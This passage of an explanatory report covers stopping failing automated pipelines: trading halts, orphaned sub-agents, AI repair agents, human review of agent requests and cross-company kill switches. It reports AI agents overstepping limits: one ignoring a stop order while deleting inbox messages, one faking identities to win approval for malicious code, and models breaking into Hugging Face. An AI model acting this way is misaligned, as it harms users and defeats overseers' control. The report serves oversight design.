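
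q × H < (1 − q) × B.

Suppose the retailer's check on complaint records breaks down. A wrong record costs £40 if it goes through, and blocking a correct one costs £2 because the customer phones to complain. If 1% of records are wrong, failing open costs an average of £0.40 per record and failing closed costs £1.98. If 10% are wrong, failing open costs £4.00 and failing closed costs £1.80. The two options cost the same when about 4.8% are wrong.

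Whether to block an input after a check fails also depends on why the check failed. Cloudflare's firewall crashed because of its own settings, so the visitors it turned away were no more suspicious than usual. NATS's system failed because of the flight plan it was reading. An input that crashes a check is more likely than average to be wrong, which is a reason to block that input but not all the others.

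Cloudflare has since chosen to fail open more often. If a settings file is corrupt, its software will return to a known good version or let traffic through without scoring it. Some services will probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed, which makes sense because H varies widely between customers. A news site may lose little if a few bots get through, while a site that holds medical records may prefer to go offline, especially when attackers have just learned of a new flaw.

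For an air traffic system, H could include a collision, so it would be hard to justify failing open by passing contradictory data to controllers. NATS could instead have made failing closed less disruptive. It estimates that replacing 80% of the system's capacity with manual entry of flight plans would take about 200 more staff and £10.75 million a year, and the panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified this. Setting aside the faulty plan would have needed far fewer people.

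### How trading halts work

Stock exchanges halt trading to keep falling prices from causing further falls. American exchanges have two kinds of halt, and the SEC approved their present form in 2012, after the flash crash of 2010. During that crash, prices recovered after a five-second pause in futures trading.

A price band is a permitted range around a share's recent price. Moise (2023) describes a rule that pauses trading in a share for five minutes if one side of the market moves outside the band and prices don't return within 15 seconds. Trading then resumes with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at a single price. The 15 seconds allow time for a brief shortage of buyers to end, and the five-minute pause lets the price adjust to real news.

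A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

On 24 August 2015 American shares opened sharply lower, and price bands repeatedly paused trading, but the market-wide halt was not triggered. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate of more than 1,000 pauses in exchange-traded funds, about 85% of the day's total. These funds own assets such as shares, and trade on an exchange. Some traded far below the value of their assets. Pauses can make such gaps harder to close, since traders need current prices for the shares a fund owns to judge what the fund is worth.

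Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of firms offering to trade, so the pauses didn't start the trouble. But the rules for restarting trading slowed the recovery. One exchange limited how far a fund's price could move in the reopening auction. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, this limit held back funds that were rebounding, caused more delays and left many orders unfilled.

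The market-wide halt came into use in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), written by American exchanges and their regulatory body with advisers from trading and investment firms, covers four market-wide halts. Each halt stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, and every S&P 500 stock traded again within 15 minutes after each halt ended. The futures exchange CME halted its contracts by hand, about a minute late each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

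China's market-wide trading-halt rule failed within days. It paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that prices reached both thresholds on 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the rule. After the first halt, prices reached the second threshold in only seven minutes of trading. On 7 January prices reached both thresholds again, the entire session lasted 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

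### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

China's experience fits a theory that trading halts can bring on the price falls they are meant to stop. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed mathematically that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier than is best for them, which can make prices swing more. If a halt covers both a main market and a smaller one, some traders move to the smaller market beforehand, and prices there become less stable.

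Chen and colleagues show that the effect doesn't require panic or any flaw in the market. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how much a share will eventually pay. Suppose the optimists own 80% of the wealth and value the share at $100, while the pessimists value it at $90. Without halts, the price is roughly the average weighted by wealth, or $98. The optimists borrow to buy more shares. If bad news arrived during a halt, they couldn't sell and might be unable to repay their loans, so before the halt begins they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money. The pessimists must buy those shares, and they will pay only $90.

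Optimists who expect a halt sell early, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. It is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and grows as the price gets closer, until a halt is almost certain. The added volatility is greater when pessimists own less of the wealth. If they own only 5%, the price without halts is $99.50, so it has further to fall.

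A tight threshold also has a benefit in the model, because it makes very large gaps between a day's highest and lowest price less likely, even though it makes medium-sized gaps more common.

The version published by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) adds evidence from real markets. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, trading increased, sharp falls became more likely, and price swings grew at an increasing rate. The model predicts this pattern, but frightening news would also make prices fall and swing more, with or without a halt.

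The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect, meaning a rush to sell as prices near a halt threshold, at the 7% and 13% thresholds in March 2020. The S&P 500 fell by 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and by 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. A study that the World Federation of Exchanges summarised in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Both studies come from organisations that run halts or represent those who do, so these organisations have an interest in the result.

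Other evidence is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that halts increased trading and supported buying, especially of the worst-hit shares. It concludes that the halts were helpful overall.

Four halts in ten days are too little evidence to answer the question. On 16 March the index reached the threshold one second after the market opened, so there was almost no trading before the halt to study. On two other days it reached the threshold in less than six minutes. Prices fell gradually only on 18 March.

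The Chinese and American rules also differ in the gap between thresholds and the length of the second halt, both of which matter to the theory. After China's first halt, another fall of two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day. After the first American halt, prices had to fall another six points, and the next halt would last only 15 minutes. The American thresholds in October 1997 were more like China's. The first stopped trading for 30 minutes after a 4.5% fall, and the second closed the market early at about 7%. The MWCB Working Group notes the view that these close, low thresholds may have added to the selling after the first halt. A magnet effect therefore seems plausible when thresholds are close together and the next halt is long, but nobody has shown a strong effect under the current American rules.

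A different trigger might help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a model that halting trading at a set level of volatility, rather than a set price, reduces the magnet effect. Hui Chen similarly suggests basing halts on direct signs that a market has stopped working. He saw no obvious signs of this in March 2020, so the market might have coped without the halts.

### Sub-agents that keep running

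An AI agent's sub-agents can also keep running after the agent is stopped. Suppose a purchasing agent has started 20 sub-agents, each running as a separate program with its own permission to buy. If an operator stops only the purchasing agent, the sub-agents, which engineers call orphans, keep buying. If the only record of each sub-agent's task was in the purchasing agent's memory, nobody can tell which purchases are duplicates. If monitoring software automatically restarts the purchasing agent five times, and each new copy starts 20 more sub-agents, 120 sub-agents will soon be running.

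One remedy is for each agent to keep a list of the agents it has started, send them the shutdown signal and wait for confirmation before stopping itself. But if the signal fails to reach one agent, it also fails to reach every agent below it. Suppose the 20 sub-agents have started 20 helpers each, and the signal has a 2% chance of failing at each step. It then reaches each helper with probability 0.98², or about 96%, so about 16 of the 400 helpers keep running.

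Permissions that expire stop orphaned sub-agents without a stop signal. For example, each sub-agent might receive permission for five minutes and have to stop unless the agent above it renews the permission. If the agent above it stops, the sub-agent runs for five more minutes at most. A shorter expiry stops orphans sooner but requires more renewals. Renewing 400 permissions every five minutes takes 80 renewals a minute, while renewing them every ten seconds takes 2,400. If the renewal service fails, healthy agents stop too. AWS had this problem in October 2025, when expired leases kept it from using servers that were working normally.

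A population cap limits how many agents can exist at once. With a cap of 50, the purchasing agent's restarts could produce no more than 50 sub-agents in total. The cap doesn't stop existing orphans, and they take up places that useful agents need. A separate program that starts all the agents has to enforce the cap, because an agent that counts only its own sub-agents misses those from earlier copies. Reid and colleagues list replicating agent populations among the failures that concern AI safety researchers, and a cap would also limit those.

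These remedies work best together. The signal stops most agents at once, the expiry time stops those the signal misses, and the cap limits how many there can be. None of them completes half-finished work, so a sub-agent also needs a rule for what to do if it has paid for an item but not yet recorded the purchase.

### AI agents that repair live systems

Some engineers want AI agents to respond first when systems fail. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, argues that agents can now do most of the work of on-call engineers, who take turns answering alarms. He proposes that agents investigate each alarm, fix what they can, and call a person only for new kinds of problems, giving that person the evidence they have collected.

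In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) agrees that agents will often succeed. He cites Ashby's law, a control-systems principle that a controller must be more complex to handle more situations. AI agents are complex enough to attempt almost any repair, but that complexity also makes them hard to predict. Hochstein expects more capable models to be even harder to predict.

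He worries most about an incident that the agents misjudge. The agents try a repair that makes things worse, then try again, and people get involved only after several attempts have failed. Those people have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have changed. They may also have to deal with agents that keep undoing their work.

This is a prediction about AI agents, but ordinary automation has already caused similar problems. During the AWS outage, engineers had to turn off an automatic failover that kept removing working capacity. People can also make a failure worse, as Knight Capital's staff did by restoring old code, so a fair comparison is between agents and tired engineers working at night.

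During the NATS failure, the on-call engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site, and more than three hours passed before anyone asked the design expert for help. An agent could have started at once, but it might only have restarted the system again and again, because the documentation was unclear and even NATS's experts didn't know enough about how the two systems worked together.

An average improvement can hide the danger Hochstein describes. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, and agents shorten 95 of them by 40 minutes each, saving 3,800 minutes. If the agents prolong the other five by 760 minutes each, or almost 13 hours, they cancel the entire saving. A company can limit this loss by allowing agents to make only reversible repairs, calling a person after the first failed attempt, and keeping a switch that suspends all repair agents at once.

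### Testing a stop before relying on it

Operators should rehearse stopping every kind of component they might have to stop. In American markets, the data systems behind the market-wide trading halt run four tests a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two. While preparing a 2019 test of a full-day closure, the exchanges found they had different plans for opening the next morning. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group also recommends that important trading firms practise receiving the halt and sending orders afterwards at least once a year.

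A rehearsal should include the people who carry out the stop. During both of its 2025 outages, Cloudflare found that its own security controls kept staff from using the tools they needed. In November, some customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that was also down. Britain's air traffic review recommends regular rehearsals that also involve airlines and airports.

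Operators also have to define a safe state, the condition in which a stopped component does the least harm. For the retailer, it differs from agent to agent:

| Component | Safe state |
|---|---|
| Intake agent | Customers' messages wait in a queue |
| Claims agent | Open claims carry the label "undecided", so the stock agent doesn't read silence as good news |
| Refund agent | It finishes the payment in progress and starts no others |
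| Stock agent | The old order stands until a supplier confirms the substitute |

Finally, the restart needs its own plan. Operators should first remove whatever caused the stop, since it may otherwise trigger another one, as NATS's faulty flight plan did. They can then let work return in stages, as a half-open circuit breaker sends one trial request before the rest. NATS began easing its flight limits at 15:24 and had lifted them all by 18:03.

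The order in which components restart also matters, because some supply information that others need. Since October 2020, CME has reopened its share-index futures five minutes before the end of a market-wide halt, so traders have a current futures price to guide them when shares reopen.

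## Can a person step in before the damage is done?

A person can approve an action before it happens, watch the pipeline as it runs and stop it if necessary, or review its work afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends combining these according to how risky and reversible each action is, because nobody can approve every step in a long chain of actions.

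| Form | Time the person has | What uses up that time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | As long as the action can wait | Queues of other requests |
| Supervision with power to stop | Until the loss becomes serious | Noticing, understanding and stopping the fault |
| Review afterwards | Until nobody can undo the action | Backlogs, and errors nobody suspects |

At the imaginary retailer, a refund can wait an hour for approval without much harm. Supervising refunds as they are paid is harder, because the retailer loses $12,000 a minute if the American refund agent pays wrong refunds at full speed. If a supervisor takes two minutes to notice the problem, five to understand it and one to stop the agent, the retailer loses $96,000. Someone who reviews supplier orders after they are placed can still step in until the lorry leaves.

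PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too fast for any supervisor to step in. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to intervene but hadn't read the warning emails. At Citigroup, a trader dismissed the warnings and approval failed, but supervision partly worked because the same trader cancelled the remaining orders within 14 minutes.

Supervising a coding agent is difficult for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's own agent, Claude Code, works without stopping. Half of these stretches, called turns, last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand last more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

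*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that dropping approvals moves the work of checking to other times rather than removing it. Someone has to define the agent's authority beforehand, the system has to keep evidence while it runs, and someone has to check the result and repair any damage afterward.

### How many reviewers does a pipeline need?

If a pipeline makes 600 decisions an hour and a person needs two minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes 1,200 minutes of work every hour, which fully occupies 20 reviewers. If the pipeline sends only 5% of decisions to a person, one reviewer can handle the resulting 30 an hour, with no time to spare.

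One reviewer still isn't enough, because requests don't arrive at even intervals and some take longer than others. Minutes lost while the queue is empty can't be used later. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and review times, the average time from a request's arrival to its decision is

T = 1/(c − a)

where c is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour and a is the number that arrive.

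| Requests an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Sending 4% of decisions to review instead of 4.5% therefore halves the wait. Sharing a queue also shortens it. Two reviewers who share a queue of 54 requests an hour are each as busy as one reviewer with 27, but the average time falls from 20 minutes to about 10.5.

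The calculation assumes a normal day. If a fault raises the share of decisions that need review from 4% to 10%, 60 requests arrive each hour and one reviewer clears 30. After three hours, 90 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about three hours. This is a load cascade in which the overloaded component is a person instead of a server. The reviewer could keep up by spending one minute on each request instead of two, but might then miss more mistakes.

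### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an AI agent. In one scenario, a user wants to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the last request looks harmless on its own.

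Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restrictions, and saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
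| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped, but it doubled the time per decision, which would halve the number of requests a reviewer can handle. The arrangement of the facts may also matter, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had reason to be suspicious. Reviewers who see one unsafe request in a thousand would probably be less alert.

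Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, spending about eight seconds on each decision. That rate depends on what counts as overreach. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

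Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command when asked to approve it. A research vendor had the testers work with the coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with such a command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

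Anthropic was measuring its own product and published the results when it made the classifier the default for many customers. The testers worked in a test environment, where destroying a file would have done them no harm. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline over a session, since people who click through requests quickly are also more likely to reach their fiftieth request.

Automation bias is excessive trust in automated output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure it, which is to let people judge a case alone, show them wrong advice, and count how often they abandon a correct answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other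 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. A retailer that requires clerks to write a reason for each rejection, but not for each approval, gives them the same incentive to let mistakes through.

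*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine studies found the bias and four didn't. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little knowledge of the subject or stake in the outcome. The radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, so expertise doesn't always prevent the bias. But the survey is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's 13.6% to engineers protecting their own systems.

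### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because an approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous requests they stop. If 3% of requests are dangerous, a reviewer who rejects exactly those requests and a reviewer who rejects 3% at random both approve 97%, but the second stops only 3% of the dangerous ones on average.

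To tell whether reviewers are checking requests or approving them unread, a company needs to know the right answer to some of the requests. It can plant known errors, or give someone plenty of time to re-examine a sample of approved requests. It can also measure whether reviewers spend longer on risky requests than on routine ones, and an approval that takes half a second is strong evidence that nobody read the details.

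Other evidence suggests that some users don't review requests at all. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do, as when a request to run a setup script doesn't include the script's contents. Because the study covered only reports of problems, it can't show how often automatic approval does no harm.

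The same users look more careful elsewhere. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, though a user can reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, even as their use of full automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions to more than 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to active monitoring. That may be right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, or to stop slow or excessive work, and neither shows that they would catch a dangerous command.

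### Sending people fewer requests

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to route requests, in which software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The software blocks actions that are always forbidden, allows those with little risk and sends the rest to a person.

Reviewing only irreversible actions could greatly reduce the load. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. At 600 decisions an hour, that would be about five decisions, which would take a reviewer ten minutes. But the estimate comes from Claude classifying actions one at a time, and a much higher share of actions would be irreversible in a pipeline that pays refunds.

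Anthropic's classifier is a large-scale test of routing. It lets most actions through, blocks risky ones so that the agent looks for another way, and calls a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic says the classifier can't replace careful human review of critical systems.

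Sending a person only the actions that are risky on their own would have let all 300 kettle refunds through, because each was small. The retailer would also have to send that person unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in defect claims for one product.

Showing people fewer requests does not guarantee closer attention either. One group in Yan's experiment set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which requests people saw, and Yan assigned later recruits only to the rules group. Still, it does not support the idea that people examine requests more closely when there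 are fewer of them.

Reid and colleagues recommend controlling the queue by setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. When requests exceed it, the system slows down, pauses its less important agents or brings in more reviewers. If the retailer caps one reviewer at 24 requests an hour and a fault raises arrivals to 60, software has to hold back 36 an hour. Customers wait longer, but the reviewer doesn't have to rush. Anthropic's figures may also be a reason to limit the length of a session, although its experiment didn't test whether a break restores attention.

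### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Reid and colleagues also recommend adding known errors to the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the retailer's reviewer handles about 4,000 requests a month and 50 of them contain planted errors. If she catches 40, her detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. A month's test can identify a reviewer who misses most errors, but it can't reliably distinguish a detection rate of 75% from one of 85%.

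The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors she missed. If she catches 80% of errors and found 40 real ones in the same month, there were about 50 in total, and she missed about ten.

The estimate holds only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Anthropic's vendor used clearly dangerous commands, while the kettle records looked normal. A retailer could plant old mistakes that it discovered too late. These would be more realistic than invented ones, but still limited to the kinds of mistake somebody eventually noticed. Reid and colleagues suggest another test, in which an expert judges past decisions again with enough time and resources, and the company compares the expert's answers with the ones reviewers gave under their usual load.

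The planted action must never run, even if the reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's experiment, the vendor changed only the text on the screen.

### Time to stop, and authority to stop

A delay before irreversible actions gives a reviewer a deadline she can usually meet. In the simple queueing model, the share of requests still undecided after t hours is

e^(−(c − a)t).

Suppose money leaves the retailer's account an hour after the refund agent orders a payment. If a reviewer can handle 30 requests an hour and 27 arrive, about 5% are still undecided when their hour is up. If 24 arrive, the share is 0.25%. The retailer must also decide what happens to the undecided requests. Paying them automatically means an overloaded reviewer approves them by default, but holding them delays customers with valid claims.

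A delay works best if the reviewer knows about it. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether the user can undo an action.

A reviewer who notices a spreading fault needs the authority to stop it. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to pause a workflow, revoke an agent's access and roll back actions, since otherwise they can approve actions but not intervene. If the clerk has to wait ten minutes for a manager's permission, the refund agent can pay out another $120,000. If an unnecessary stop costs $2,000, she should stop the agent at once when there is more than a 1-in-60 chance that the fault is real. A company that punishes every false alarm discourages her from doing so.

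The control also has to work without the agent's cooperation. Yan reports that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Does human review only shift the blame?

Critics object that a company can add a reviewer mainly to have someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A clerk with two minutes, a record marked "defective" and no access to the customer's message can't prevent the kettle refunds, but her name is on every approval. Amazon's peer-review rule after the Kiro incident, or a law requiring human oversight, could put reviewers in the same position if they have too little time or information.

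*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition for real oversight. It must be possible to trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. The clerk neither understood the system's behaviour nor could influence it.

Agents can mislead even a well-informed reviewer because they often write the explanations that accompany their requests. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that during a British government test, an Anthropic model created fake online identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. Reviewers therefore need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Hossain and colleagues tested screens that showed actions and file histories from a separate recorder, and Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations.

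Defenders of human review reply that people catch failures that automated checks weren't built for, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 commands that it should have blocked, and only six testers refused one. Testers therefore caught about 5% of the classifier's misses, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked.

The 52 cases in which Claude Code exceeded its instructions suggest the opposite. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, and the classifier missed about nine. Because somebody noticed every mistake in the collection, it can't show how many mistakes people miss, but it does show that users have an advantage in knowing what they agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the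 user had agreed to it. The employee knew what she had meant by "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), while the paid testers lacked such knowledge because they had no project of their own.

The retailer can give its clerk a similar advantage by showing her the customer's original message beside the complaint record.

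## Who can limit or stop a pipeline that crosses organisations?

The retailer can put the customer's message on its clerk's screen because it owns both, but it has no such control over the companies it deals with. Suppose the stock agent sends its cancellations to an order agent run by the kettle manufacturer, and an outside payment firm pays the refunds. On the night after the 300 complaints, the stock agent cancels 2,000 kettles. The manufacturer's agent accepts, sells the kettles to another shop and cuts its order for heating elements. The retailer can correct its records the next morning, but by then the kettles have been sold and the heating element supplier has lost business.

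### Three settings

Reid and colleagues classify groups of agents by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. One organisation may govern every agent, several may agree on shared rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority.

| Setting | Example | Who can set limits | Who can see a cascade | Who can halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The retailer's four agents | The retailer | The retailer, if its logs cover the whole chain | The retailer |
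| Shared rules | Retailer, manufacturer and payment firm | Each company for its own agents, and the contract for what passes between them | Nobody in full, unless the companies pool their records | Each company for its own part |
| Open internet | An unknown seller's agent | Each company for its own agents | Possibly nobody | Nobody for the whole chain |

A company can move from one setting to another without deciding to. If a retailer's customer asks an AI assistant to write her complaint, an agent that the retailer doesn't control has joined the pipeline. Reid and colleagues warn that companies that built a service for human customers can overlook this. They don't see the same effect when a retailer rents a model from a vendor, because they count the two companies as jointly running one agent.

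### When companies share rules

In the kettle case, the payment firm sees 300 refunds of £40 but not the complaints behind them, and the manufacturer sees one cancelled order. Only the retailer could connect the two, and it doesn't know what the manufacturer's agent did next. To reconstruct the chain, the companies need a common reference number that follows a complaint through all three systems. Reid and colleagues also recommend that each company cryptographically sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature shows that the company vouched for the record, but the record can still be wrong.

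The manufacturer can't change the stock agent's authority, but it can limit what its own agent accepts. For example, it could hold any cancellation of more than 500 kettles until a person at the retailer confirms it. The payment firm could cap each shop's daily refunds. These limits work even if the retailer's own limits fail. The US Market Access Rule similarly requires brokers to check their customers' orders.

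Shared rules also have to define words. The retailer's agent might use "cancelled" for an order it may restore tomorrow, while the manufacturer's agent takes it as permission to sell the stock. A message schema that only checks whether the field contains a permitted word would not catch this difference.

A deal made on out-of-date permissions is harder to undo when the other party is a separate company. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Because the seller is a separate company, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could impose a clearance period during which either side can withdraw.

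A 24-hour clearance period alone would probably not have been enough to catch the error in the kettle order, because the error could go unnoticed for weeks. The manufacturer's request for confirmation would at least have made someone look at the order.

When many companies use one marketplace, its operator can see patterns that no participant can. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest insurer at once. That insurer raises its price, and the agents all move to the next one. The operator could slow this cycle by delaying each switch, or pause switching when too many agents move together.

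Reid and colleagues recommend secret thresholds for circuit breakers that protect a shared resource, so that agents can't exploit them. Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, which may encourage some traders to sell before a halt. Secrecy reduces that incentive but also makes it harder for honest participants to prepare for a stop.

### Agreeing on a signal to stop

Companies can agree in advance on a message that tells one another's agents to stop. The message has to identify the suspect agent and when its errors began, and specify whether the recipient should hold new orders or also reverse old ones. The recipient needs proof of who sent it, or a competitor could halt the retailer's orders with a forged message. The recipient also has to pass the message on, because if the manufacturer stops but doesn't tell its supplier of heating elements, the cascade continues there.

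The company that notices a fault may have too little reason to send the signal. Suppose that pausing orders costs the retailer £1,000 whether or not the fault is real. If it is real, the pause saves the retailer £2,000 and the manufacturer £30,000. Considering only its own losses, the retailer should pause when the chance of a fault is above

£1,000/£2,000 = 50%.

If it also counts the manufacturer's losses, the threshold falls to

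£1,000/£32,000 ≈ 3%.

A contract that makes the retailer pay for the damage its agents cause would lower the retailer's own threshold to about 3%. It might also make the retailer reluctant to admit a fault, so the contract could let the retailer pay less if it gives a prompt warning.

### On the open internet

Companies whose agents interact without shared rules have no contract to rely on, and sometimes can't tell who is on the other side. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unknown agent as untrusted. A company can then give its own agent a narrow task and few powers, or let it deal only with agents that have voluntarily adopted common standards. The retailer could let its stock agent request prices from unknown sellers but not pay them.

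In July 2026 the company best placed to notice a problem couldn't stop it. Sky News Arabia's *بنك إنجلترا* recounts that OpenAI's models, acting on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's incident report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and could defend its own systems, but it couldn't switch off the agents. OpenAI could, but it didn't establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. This was an intrusion, not an error passing through a business pipeline, but a company harmed by an honest mistake on the open internet would also depend on another company to end it.

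Per-agent limits also become unreliable when one person can run many agents. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which found more than 1.5 million agents but could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of about 88 agents each. If the retailer allowed each customer's agent one £40 refund, a person with 88 agents could claim £3,520. A per-person limit would prevent this, but the retailer would have to know which agents belong to whom.

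Technical standards exist for proving an agent's identity, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because no central service can reach everyone who might accept it. Short expiry times help, but they work less well for agents that run for months.

Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure, such as a public directory of tools for agents. The operators would have to stop and roll back their systems together, and no standards body has convened them to plan this. It is also unclear whether an operator that triggered such a halt would have legal protection against claims from the businesses it interrupted.

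### When everyone uses the same provider

The retailer, the manufacturer and the payment firm may all use the same language model or cloud service without knowing it. If that service fails or starts making a new kind of mistake, cutting the links between the companies doesn't help, because each connects to the service directly. Reid and colleagues point out that a company usually can't find out which models its partners use unless their agreement requires disclosure.

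Only the provider can fix a shared service for all the firms that use it, but its kill switch also affects all of them. UK Finance (2026), a banking industry body, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once, as could a security breach at a common provider.

A customer can protect itself with a substitute provider, but the substitute may depend on the same cloud or become overloaded when everyone switches. If a provider with 60% of the market fails and all its customers move elsewhere, the remaining providers face 2.5 times their usual load, just as Microsoft's working servers had to take on the traffic of those that had stopped. The retailer could test its switch successfully on a quiet Sunday and still find no capacity during a real outage. It would help to pay for a contract that reserves capacity.

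The second model also has to be able to do the job. If the retailer receives 10,000 complaints a day, it could send 5% of them to the second model, which would give staff 500 results to check each day. Staff would then learn what mistakes the model makes before they had to rely on it.

An exit plan describes how a company would leave a provider for good, including how it would move its data and rebuild its software elsewhere. If the move takes two months, the plan is useful when a provider goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but not during an outage like AWS's 14-hour failure in October 2025. For a short outage, the retailer may do better to store complaints in a queue and let staff handle the urgent ones, which requires no second model.

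### What European law requires

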